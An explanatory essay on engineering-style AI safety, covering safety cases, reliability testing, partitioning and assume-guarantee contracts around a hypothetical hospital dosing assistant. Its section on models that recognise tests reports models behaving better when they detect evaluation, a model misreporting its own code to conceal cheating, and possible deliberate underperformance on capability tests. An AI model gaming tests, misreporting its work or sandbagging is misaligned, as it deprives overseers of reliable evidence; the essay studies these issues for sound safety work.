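# Engineering-style AI safety: testing parts separately and predicting safety properties in advance

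## The argument for engineering-style AI safety

Engineering-style AI safety is the view that developers should justify the safety of an AI system much as engineers justify the safety of a nuclear reactor. Developers would divide the system into parts, specify what each part must do, and test each part against its specification. They would state the safety properties they expect before running the tests, then combine the results in a written argument that others can check. The more usual practice in AI is to finish the system and then judge it by feeding it inputs and looking at its outputs. No single author defends the engineering view in full. Its pieces come from dependability engineering (the study of how to justify trust in computer systems whose failure would have serious consequences), a newer literature on safety arguments for AI, and proposals to build AI out of simpler components.

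### What a safety case is

In engineering, a safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) gives a similar definition and divides a case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or one of its parts, for instance that a reactor's shutdown software responds within two seconds. Evidence can come from the design, the development process, tests or earlier use. The argument links the evidence to the claim, and its strength depends on its type. A proof that a program meets its specification settles the claim, reliability tests support a numerical failure rate, and the fact that experienced staff followed a recognised standard gives only indirect support. The evidence for one claim may itself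 be a claim with its own smaller safety case, so a case for a whole plant can rest on cases for its computer systems, which rest in turn on cases for their hardware and software.

Good test results alone do not make a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, points out that a safety case must argue that the risk is acceptable, and that its readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. A safety case also holds only within a stated scope. The paper's illustrative sketch for an AI model sets the risk limit at a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case. Typically the developer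 writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides.

Safety cases spread mainly through British industry, often after a disaster. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and traced the practice back to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, which led to a licensing law for nuclear sites. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. The railways followed in 1994, after two serious accidents and during privatisation, and military procurement followed in 1996. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, explains that until the 1970s British law prescribed workplace safety rule by rule and lagged behind new technology. An act of 1974 set a general goal instead, and operators then had to show how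 they met it. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, higher-risk residential buildings also came to need what amounts to a safety case.

Evidence that any of this prevents accidents is weak. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better, and found no empirical evidence that regulation works better with safety cases than without them. They also note that aircraft certification does not require a safety case, so aviation's extremely low accident rates are not evidence for using one. A British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft blamed, among other things, a tick-box attitude to the safety case. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, now lists the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors, alongside a list of common faults. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapt one of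 the Nimrod inquiry's remedies to AI. They propose that a separate team of outside experts should write a "risk case" arguing against the system, and that the regulator should read it together with the safety case.

### A dosing assistant

A hypothetical hospital assistant proposes drug doses. All the numbers given for it are also invented, but the setting is realistic. Sujan and colleagues report that in 2016 the information centre of England's National Health Service already required makers and operators of health software to submit a clinical safety case. When a doctor names a patient and a drug, the assistant's four components act in turn.

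| Component | Receives | Delivers | Specification (invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document retriever | Patient's name and number, drug | Patient's weight and kidney results; the hospital's guideline for the drug | Right patient and current guideline in 999 of 1,000 requests |
| Language model | The retrieved documents, the doctor's request | A proposed dose with a short reason | Dose agrees with the retrieved documents in 995 of 1,000 requests |
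| Dose-limit checker | Proposed dose, drug, the retrieved weight | Pass or block | Blocks every dose above the limit for that drug and weight |
| Pharmacist | Proposal, reason, retrieved documents | Approval, correction or refusal | Catches nine of every ten wrong doses that arrive |

A component is a piece of a system with a defined boundary, inputs, outputs and specification. The checker is a conventional program with a table of limits, short enough for an engineer to read in full. It is also a guard, a component that checks or limits another component's output while the system runs. The system is everything whose joint behaviour can cause the harm, so it includes the pharmacist and the doctor as well as the software. Clymer and colleagues draw an equally wide boundary around what they call a "macrosystem", which includes the AI models, the ordinary software around them and the people who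 review flagged outputs.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is an approved wrong dose, ready for the patient. If the language model proposes ten times the correct amount and the checker blocks it, the model has failed but the hazard has not arisen. Engineers cannot identify the hazard by examining the model alone, so *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the system and its purpose. Once engineers know what an AI system is for, they can list the harms, estimate their size, and work out how dependable each part has to be.

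Black-box testing means judging a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs. A black-box test of the dosing assistant might run it on 10,000 old prescriptions and compare the doses it approved with those a panel of senior pharmacists chose. The testers would not look at which documents the retriever fetched or how the model used them.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Put together from its various defenders, the argument runs:

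1. Grave harms must be rarer than tests of the whole system can show.
2. Engineers can divide an AI system into parts that they specify and test separately.
3. Results on the parts, with an argument about how the parts interact, support a claim about the whole.
4. A property that developers state before a test gives stronger evidence than one they describe afterwards.

Therefore safety cases for AI should rest on separately tested parts and on predictions made in advance.

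The premise about rare harms is the oldest of the four and comes from work on critical software. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the 1998 definition, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, apply it to AI in their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They argue that testing is not enough and that engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails, and why it has the critical properties they require. Suppose the hospital will accept one seriously wrong dose in a million proposals, and the assistant makes 500 proposals a day. At that rate, a million proposals take about five and a half years, by which time the hospital will probably have replaced the language model. The premise is not an argument against black-box tests for milder faults. If one proposal in 200 misspells the drug's name, the staff will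 notice within days.

Whether an AI system can be divided into testable parts depends largely on where the divisions are drawn. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the model from the rest of the system. They treat the model as an untrusted black box, since nobody knows exactly how it works, and rely for safety on external checks, separation between functions, and enough layers that no single failure causes an accident. This approach suits a self-driving car, which contains plenty of conventional engineering, but they acknowledge that it suits a general-purpose assistant much less well. When the product is a language model with a thin wrapper, most of the function is inside the black box, and even specifying a correct output is hard.

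Conjecture, an AI safety company whose closing its co-founder Connor Leahy announced in March 2026, wanted to divide the model's own reasoning into parts. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) compare AI development with a story about the database company Oracle, whose engineers reportedly had to run millions of tests after changing a single line of tangled code. Unlike Oracle's engineers, developers of neural networks cannot test a small piece of the system by itself, so Leahy and Alfour deny that the "evals" AI companies run on their models count as tests at all. They think the premise is false of current models and propose to make it true by building AI differently. The company's earlier proposal, *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), was to combine simpler systems that reason in human-like steps, and to record every place where a step works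 without anyone understanding why. For the dosing assistant, this would mean splitting up the language model's job, perhaps into reading the kidney result, finding the right line of the guideline and calculating the dose, with a test for each. The 2024 roadmap put full cognitive emulation in the last of five phases, so it is better evidence of what the premise would require than of whether anyone can meet those requirements.

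Clymer and colleagues give the fullest procedure for reasoning from the parts of a system to the whole, in six steps modelled on traditional failure analysis. The developer defines the system and the decision at stake, specifies the outcomes to rule out, and justifies assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the model. The developer then splits the system into subsystems, argues that each is unlikely to cause one of those outcomes alone, and looks for ways several could cause one together. Their example of a subsystem is an AI agent and the classifier that monitors its outputs, so they too do not divide the model itself.

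Most of the difficulty is in that last step. It is easy for a few properties, such as response time, which Bishop and Bloomfield mention. Each subsystem gets a time budget, and the whole meets its target if the budgets add up to no more than the target and every subsystem keeps to its own. Dose safety does not add up in this way. Suppose a child weighs 20 kg, the drug calls for 5 mg per kilogram, and the retriever fetches the record of a 70 kg adult with the same surname. The model correctly works out 350 mg from that record, instead of the 100 mg the child needs. The checker looks up the limit for 70 kg and passes the dose. Both have met their specifications, and the retriever's specification allows one such error in a thousand. Only the pharmacist could still catch the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby note that accidents come from complexity and tight coupling between parts, as well as from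 faults in the parts themselves. Stroud quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". Her remark would refute a claim that good parts make a good whole, but not the weaker premise above, which also requires an argument about how the parts interact. That argument may turn out to be the larger part of the work.

The premise about stating properties in advance has the least support in these sources. Leahy and Alfour observe that the builders of bridges, aeroplanes and reactors routinely predict and bound the effects of what they build before they build it. Conjecture complained in 2023 that AI developers lacked this foresight, because they could not use the known regularities in how models improve with scale to predict which abilities a new model would have. These are points about good engineering practice, but the premise also claims that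 test results are better evidence for a property if the developer stated it beforehand. Developers who look at the results first can nearly always find some reassuring property that fits them. If they have already written down that the checker will block all 2,000 overdoses in a test set, the results can prove them wrong. Bishop and Bloomfield also want the safety case to begin with the design, but mostly because adding one afterwards is slow and expensive.

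Even some people who write safety cases disagree on this point. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is meant for AI systems that developers can show to be safe only by evaluating them continually and discovering things as they go, and one of its standard patterns is "discovery-driven evaluation". If many AI systems are like that, advance predictions will cover only the hazards somebody has already thought of, and developers will need another method for the rest. The paper also assembles safety cases from reusable modules, but a safety case can be modular even if nobody can separate the model itself into parts.

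A reader can also accept one half of the conclusion without the other, because the case for testing parts rests on the first three premises and the case for advance prediction rests on the fourth. The case for advance prediction would apply equally to a single undivided model. The argument's defenders disagree about which harms to fear. Leahy and Alfour expect AI on its present path to replace humanity, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that such threats were remote and a distraction from the harms of systems slightly more capable than those in use. The argument requires only that some harms, such as a fatal overdose, are grave enough that they must be very rare.

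### Bumpers instead of arguments

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay that gives its author's own opinions, takes the opposite approach. It discusses how to keep early AI systems about as capable as human experts from being misaligned, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. A developer trains a model as well as current methods allow and audits it in several ways at once, including by examining its internal activity and by trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the likely cause, returns to an earlier stage of training, and tries again. Monitoring continues after release. The hope is that the loop ends after a few rounds with no more warning signs, and that a model which gets through is then very likely to be safe.

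The essay says that this approach "largely gives up" on making highly confident, principled arguments for safety, because the author expects there won't be time to develop them. On this view, developers will not soon understand models well enough to predict whether a particular attempt to train a safe one will succeed, and competition will not let them wait until they do. Their understanding will be more like today's machine learning than like aerospace engineering. This directly challenges the premise about advance prediction, because the author grants that such predictions would be valuable but denies that anyone can make them in time.

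Bloomfield and Rushby reject the plan for nearly the opposite reason. They regard aligning an opaque model as intractable, while the essay's author thinks existing techniques can probably do it, at least under good conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby also start by asking how much assurance the possible harm calls for, and design towards that. The essay sets aside how much confidence a developer should have, and argues that whatever level is achievable in the near future will be easier to reach with bumpers than with a deeper science. One could accept that and still conclude that the achievable level is too low to release the system.

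The essay acknowledges several weaknesses in the plan. Each round of catching a fault and retraining favours models that slip past the checks, so with only two or three checks, a few rounds could let a dangerous model through. With a full set of excellent checks, the loop might be safe to run thousands of times. The plan also stops being reliable once systems reason much better than people do, and it depends on having about half a dozen "largely-independent" checks. That raises the same question about interaction as the dosing assistant, whose model and checker both relied on the same wrong weight. The essay proposes that researchers look for shared blind spots by deliberately building misaligned models and trying to get them past the whole set of checks. If any get through, the checks need work, but the essay treats a failure to get one through as only indirect evidence of safety, because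 models can be misaligned in so many ways.

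## What black-box testing can show

The premise that testing the whole system cannot show that grave harms are rare enough is partly statistical. Any target failure rate requires a minimum number of tests to support it, and that minimum is enough only if the system passes every test.

### How many tests a target needs

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the result of one test makes no other result more or less likely. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who see n passes and want to claim a failure rate below p need that outcome to be improbable for any system whose rate is p or worse. If they want confidence C, its probability may be at most 1 − C:

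(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. To show with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million, they need about 4.6 million. Most of the increase comes from the lower failure rate, because a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests, while going from 95% to 99% confidence requires only about half as many again.

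*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that 95% confidence here means that software worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The probability that the software is good enough also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

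If the hospital's dosing assistant approves no wrong dose in the test on 10,000 old prescriptions, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about one in 3,300. The hospital's target of one in a million is 300 times stricter, and the 4.6 million trials for that target would take 25 years at 500 proposals a day. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to show a rate below one in 1,000 from 3,000 to about 4,700, provided nobody changes the system. If the developers repair the fault, they have a new system and must start the count again.

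### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets the best-known target. Bloomfield and Rushby trace it to a rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the whole working life of all aircraft of a given type. With up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, this means roughly one failure in 10^9 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this rate still leaves about a one in ten chance that a given system will fail somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

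Their paper and another from 1993 showed that testing alone cannot establish such a rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait 114,155 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

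Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing is likely to keep running. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. After a billion hours without failure, or about 115,000 years, the observer can therefore give only even odds of another billion. By the zero-failure formula, 99% confidence that a system meets the aviation target would require more than half a million years of operation without a failure.

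Finding and fixing faults does not close the gap, because testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years.

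Systems that seldom act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and engineers can test ten inputs a second, they could verify even the one in a billion target in about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports that a simple test set-up at a British defence laboratory ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, including checking each answer. At that speed, 4.6 million tests take four hours on one core. The hospital's figure of 25 years therefore overstates how long it would take to test the software alone, which can process old or invented cases day and night. But the system also includes a pharmacist, who would need about 40 working years to review 4.6 million proposals at one minute each, and somebody would have to know the right dose in every case.

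### Conditions on the tests

A count of failure-free tests supports a claim about real use only if the tests resemble real use. Testers must therefore draw their cases at random from what engineers call the operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in real use. They must also be able to recognise failures, and they need reason to think that the future will be like the past.

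A hospital can sample its own past requests, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant has a harder task because people find new uses for it after release. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. As late as 2021, Dong, Huang and colleagues wrote in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that they knew of only two recent works that explicitly used the operational profile to test such components. They also distinguished tests that estimate a failure rate from tests that look for failures. If a team of attackers breaks a model in 40 of 200 attempts, the developer learns of 40 weaknesses, but 20% is not the model's failure rate in ordinary use.

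Attackers can change the usage profile by deliberately choosing inputs that make the model fail. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might turn up by chance once in a million ordinary conversations, but once somebody posts it online, other people can use it as often as they like. Even though the model has not changed and earlier tests may have measured its ordinary failure rate correctly, that rate no longer predicts the harm.

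The judge of the test results has to make errors less often than the system being tested. Suppose the hospital's panel of senior pharmacists misjudges one dose in 1,000. In 4.6 million tests they would make about 4,600 wrong judgements, while an assistant that only just met the one in a million target would produce four or five wrong doses. Testers can also carry little evidence over after an update, because, as Littlewood and Strigini warned, a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount. Developers of language models release new versions often.

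The formula is also wrong if failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao use a model with two numbers, x for the chance of failure on any one test and λ for the chance that one failure follows another. When tests are independent, the probability of n passes is (1 − x)^n, as before. If λ is 1, every test gives the same result, so the probability of n passes is 1 − x however large n is, and a thousand tests provide no more evidence than one. Real systems lie somewhere between these two cases. For example, if the dosing assistant handles one rare drug wrongly every time and the old prescriptions don't include that drug, testing more prescriptions from the same wards will not help find the error.

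### Models that recognise tests

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a difficulty that did not arise in the 1993 work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can detect tests by asking them to tell apart 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing earns 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best in that family. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

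These scores measure an ability that the researchers prompted the models to use. Evidence from late 2026 conflicts on whether models act on it unprompted. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When a line was added saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, tests that look like tests will make such models seem more honest than they are.

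In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, upwards if the stated purpose was correct and downwards if it was wrong. This suggests that what a model infers about a test's purpose matters more than whether it recognises the test. It may also help explain the Fable result, since the added line mentioned both the benchmark and its purpose.

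Anthropic's figures show that awareness of tests is common, but not how it affects behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, the company gave little or no indication of whether behaviour became better or worse, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

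More tests reduce random error, but they don't remove the bias that arises when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured failure rate will be a tenth of the true rate, so testers will need 30,000 tests where the formula gives 3,000. If the model recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them, no number of tests will reveal its failures.

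Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use, which also brings them closer to the operational profile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour from a simulated deployment, based on the company's internal use of its coding agent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, such simulations, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. These simulations can't cover uses that nobody has thought of yet, and extrapolating from them to very rare behaviour raises separate problems.

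### Adding what engineers already know

Aircraft fly with software that nobody tested for 115,000 years, and their safety record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by arguing that the even-odds calculation applies only to an observer who knows nothing else about the system, and engineers who have examined its design and construction know a good deal more.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with test results. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a set of probabilities for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could honestly supply. Salako and Zhao describe the conservative version, which requires only beliefs that evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000. It gives the least favourable result from all the sets of probabilities that fit those beliefs.

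In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect it to run for another 10n hours. Someone with no prior knowledge would put the chance of that at one in 11.

A short calculation separates what the test contributes from what the engineers already believed. Suppose that a faulty system fails at some unknown rate r per hour. After n failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next 10n is

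0.05 × (e^(−nr) − e^(−11nr)) / (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−nr)).

This never exceeds about 3.6%, whatever r is. But before the test, the engineers were already 95% confident that the system could never fail, so they put the chance of failure at 5% at most. Most of the assurance therefore comes from that prior confidence, and the test removes some of the remaining doubt.

Much then depends on whether the 95% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, they put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row, each on a product shown to be ultra-reliable. They concluded that combining a good track record with a long failure-free test helps, but not dramatically. Bloomfield and Rushby instead examine the particular system in detail, which can give stronger grounds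 than a track record if the system is simple enough to understand.

Nobody could be 95% confident that the hospital's language model has no faults, because the hospital's specification allows it five wrong doses in 1,000. That confidence is more plausible for the dose-limit checker, because an engineer can read the whole program. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on external checks for the same reason.

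Even with the tenfold gain, confidence for 10^9 hours of operation would need 10^8 hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the figure further by bootstrapping, in which engineers justify one period of use at a time. A new type of aircraft has few copies in service during its first year, so its makers might need confidence for only 10^5 hours, which 10^4 hours of failure-free testing would support. Ten copies tested in parallel would finish in six weeks. The first year of service then becomes evidence for the second, when more aircraft are flying, and so on.

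Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence. He also points out that the method exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and that later experience only lowers the estimate, which fits the British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

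That reply is sound if the prior confidence was justified. If the engineers were overconfident, the first year's passengers bear the risk, and they cannot check the engineers' reasoning before boarding. Bootstrapping also requires that the system and its surroundings stay much the same, or at least an argument that the changes don't matter. An aircraft type can serve for decades, but a hospital that replaces its language model every year would have to start again each time.

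### What black-box tests do well

Many useful targets are far less strict than one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. Three thousand tests can establish a failure rate of one in 1,000, if the conditions hold. Some programs are so small that testers can try every possible input. Ashmore estimated that a 32-core computer could do this within a day for software that takes three small whole numbers and three yes-or-no settings.

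He also gives a practical reason for measuring modest reliability instead of assuming perfection. A plant might have a software part and a mechanical part that back each other up, and a third part that can cause a failure alone. The mechanical part fails with probability one in 100 and the third part with probability one in 100,000. If engineers assume that the software never fails, they will spend their effort on the third part. But if the evidence supports only a failure probability of one in 100 for the software, the two backup parts fail together about once in 10,000, assuming independent failures, and are the more urgent problem.

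Black-box testing also needs no theory of how the system works, which is a large advantage for AI because developers often don't know what a model can do until they try it. Tests can reveal things that nobody was looking for. When peralice first ran Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks that offer chances to cheat, the model seemed almost never to cheat. The automatic grader had marked a few attempts as cheating, but the model's explanations made these look like grader mistakes. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. Finding this deception didn't require predicting it, but somebody had to read the outputs carefully.

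Concluding that a model is safe because it did nothing dangerous in the tests does require a theory, which developers often leave unstated. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines the tests that AI companies use to look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design biological weapons. The evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design easier stand-in tasks, and treat the model as safe to release if it can't do them. This reasoning works only if the list is complete, if anything that can do the dangerous task can also do the stand-in, and if the evaluators have got the model to perform at its best. The formula for failure rates does not help here, because one capable attacker with a good method of prompting may succeed even if thousands of ordinary attempts would fail.

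Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because experts can try to anticipate people's methods. They see no clear way to justify them for a model that causes harm on its own, since it might find a route no human would think of or deliberately underperform in the tests. Forecasts about future models need still more assumptions. For instance, warning signs must appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for somebody to notice them and stop.

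Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend all such assumptions, with outside experts as judges, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. The demand to publish follows easily from the argument, but the halt is harder to justify from it alone, because it also depends on how harmful the model might be and on the consequences of delay. They still think developers should probably run the tests even when the assumptions cannot be defended. If a model completes a dangerous task, the developer has learned of a danger even if the list of threats was incomplete.

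## What makes a part separately testable

The hospital would need millions of trials of the whole dosing assistant to support its target, and a pharmacist would have to read the proposal in each one. The dose-limit checker is much quicker to test. If its table covers 500 drugs and it accepts weights in whole kilograms from 1 to 200, testers can try the highest permitted dose and the next dose up for every combination. That makes 200,000 tests, which take about ten minutes at 320 tests a second. But the results are useful only if the checker behaves in the hospital as it did in testing.

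### Four conditions

A component is separately testable if testers can judge it against its own specification without the rest of the system. They need to know where it begins and ends, since a checker that looks up limits in a shared database is a different component from one with its own table of limits. They need a specification definite enough that some results would count as failures. All the component's interactions with its surroundings have to pass through a known interface, meaning a known set of inputs and outputs. The specification also has to state the assumptions of use, the conditions under which its guarantees hold.

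The condition on interfaces is easy to break without noticing. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, gives the example of Concorde's tyres. Engineers could specify how much weight a tyre had to bear, how it shed water and how much heat it gave off once the wheels were up. But a disintegrating tyre could also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, and engineers couldn't have found that hazard by examining the tyre alone because it also depended on the aircraft. Rushby concluded that certifying parts in complete isolation is infeasible in general. For software, he proposed a narrower approach in which engineers certify each program for a given aircraft and rely only on stated assumptions about the other programs on board.

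Parts can also affect each other through the thing they control, which in the hospital is the patient. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* lists this route among the interfaces engineers overlook. If two doctors order the same painkiller for one patient on the same afternoon, the checker examines each request alone and may pass two doses that are each safe but dangerous together.

### Partitioning

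Partitioning stops a fault in one part from reaching another by any route except the declared interface. Older airliners achieved this with little extra work because the autopilot, the flight management system and other functions each ran on their own computer. When several functions share a computer, a faulty program can overwrite another's memory or take all the processor's time. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, cites the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft, in which data from a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. Spatial partitioning protects each program's memory and devices, while temporal partitioning protects its access to the processor and other shared resources.

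Rushby's proposed standard is that software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. A program protected this way runs the same whether the other partitions are full or empty, so engineers can test it on the real computer with the others empty, or with simple stand-ins that supply its inputs. He acknowledges that the standard needs refining for programs that exchange data, as most do. Partitioning also doesn't protect a program from bad data that arrives through the proper channel. This is a particular problem for language models, because text that a model receives as data can also act as an instruction.

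For the dosing assistant, partitioning means that the language model cannot alter the checker's table or prevent the checker from running. If the model can run code and change files on the same machine, the 200,000 tests are weak evidence of how the checker will behave tomorrow. Partitioning also saves work, because without it engineers have to assure every program on a shared computer to the standard of the most critical one.

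Badly placed boundaries between parts also cause problems. On many airliners, the autothrottle managed thrust and the autopilot managed pitch, even though changing either one affects the other. Rushby quotes an engineer who complained that the two systems constantly disrupted each other. He also says this separation led to some of the complicated control modes that confuse pilots. Confusion of this kind has been blamed for numerous fatal crashes.

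### Contracts

A contract sets out what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) includes one for a car's speed control. This contract assumes a target speed of at least 0 and below 150. It guarantees that the actual speed will not exceed a constant target and will change by less than 2 from one step to the next. Contracts can also include a degree of confidence. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) describes a pressure sensor whose suppliers know it performs worse in extreme cold, so its contract limits the guarantee to a stated temperature range.

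Engineers combine contracts by assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits to Amir Pnueli. If part A guarantees G whenever assumption H holds, and part B ensures H, then the two together guarantee G. The people who test A don't need B itself, only a reason to believe that B ensures H. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020) accepts formal proof as evidence for some components and ordinary testing for black boxes, with the contract determining what the tests must check.

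The dose-limit checker's contract might look like this:

| Clause | Content | Responsible | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about units | The dose is a number of milligrams | Language model | Inspect the units in 3,000 of the model's proposals |
| Assumption about weight | The weight is this patient's present weight in kilograms | Retriever and ward staff | Weigh a random sample of patients and compare with the retrieved figures |
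| Main guarantee | No dose above the limit for that drug and weight passes | Checker | Run the 200,000 tests around the limits |
| Fallback guarantee | A missing or impossible value leads to a block | Checker | Send blanks, unknown drugs, negative doses and a weight of 700 kg |

Developers can test the checker's guarantees on the checker alone, but not its assumptions about its inputs. Suppose the limit for one drug is 8 mg per kilogram, so a 20 kg child may have up to 160 mg. The checker should pass 160 mg and block 161 mg. But if the language model writes "0.5" for a dose in grams, the checker treats it as 0.5 mg and passes a dose of 500 mg, about three times the child's limit. The developers could remove the assumption about units by making the checker block any dose without "mg" beside it. They can't do the same for the assumption that the weight is the child's, because 70 kg is an ordinary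 weight and the checker can't detect from the number alone that it belongs to someone else.

Writing out the contracts also shows that the retriever's specification covers fetching the right patient's record, but not whether the weight in it is recent. If a patient has gone from 90 kg to 60 kg since the last weighing, the checker will apply a limit that is 50% too high, even though both components have met their specifications.

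Suppose the hospital closes the gap, so that the right, current weight arrives in 999 of 1,000 requests and the unit is right in 9,999 of 10,000. Even if the checker never fails, its main guarantee covers only the requests in which both assumptions hold, so overdoses could pass in up to 11 of every 10,000 requests. This limit is the sum of the two error rates, and it holds even if the errors tend to occur together. It is much too loose to show that the system meets a target of one in a million, although many of the wrong weights would do no harm. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for machine-learned components, links uncertain contracts in a similar way. It gives each component a separate guarantee for each operating situation, and uses the guarantees of one component to support the assumptions of the next.

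### Circular assumptions

Assume-guarantee reasoning can go wrong when each part's assumption depends on the other's guarantee. Suppose weights are often missing from the hospital's records, so the retriever estimates them from the last approved dose. At 5 mg per kilogram, a dose of 100 mg implies a weight of 20 kg. The retriever now guarantees the right weight if the last dose was right, and the language model guarantees the right dose if the weight is right.

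If a 350 mg dose gets through once for the 20 kg child, the retriever will infer a weight of 70 kg, the model will propose 350 mg again, and the checker will pass it. Both contracts hold throughout. "If H then G" and "if G then H" are both true when H and G are both false, so together they don't prove that either H or G is true.

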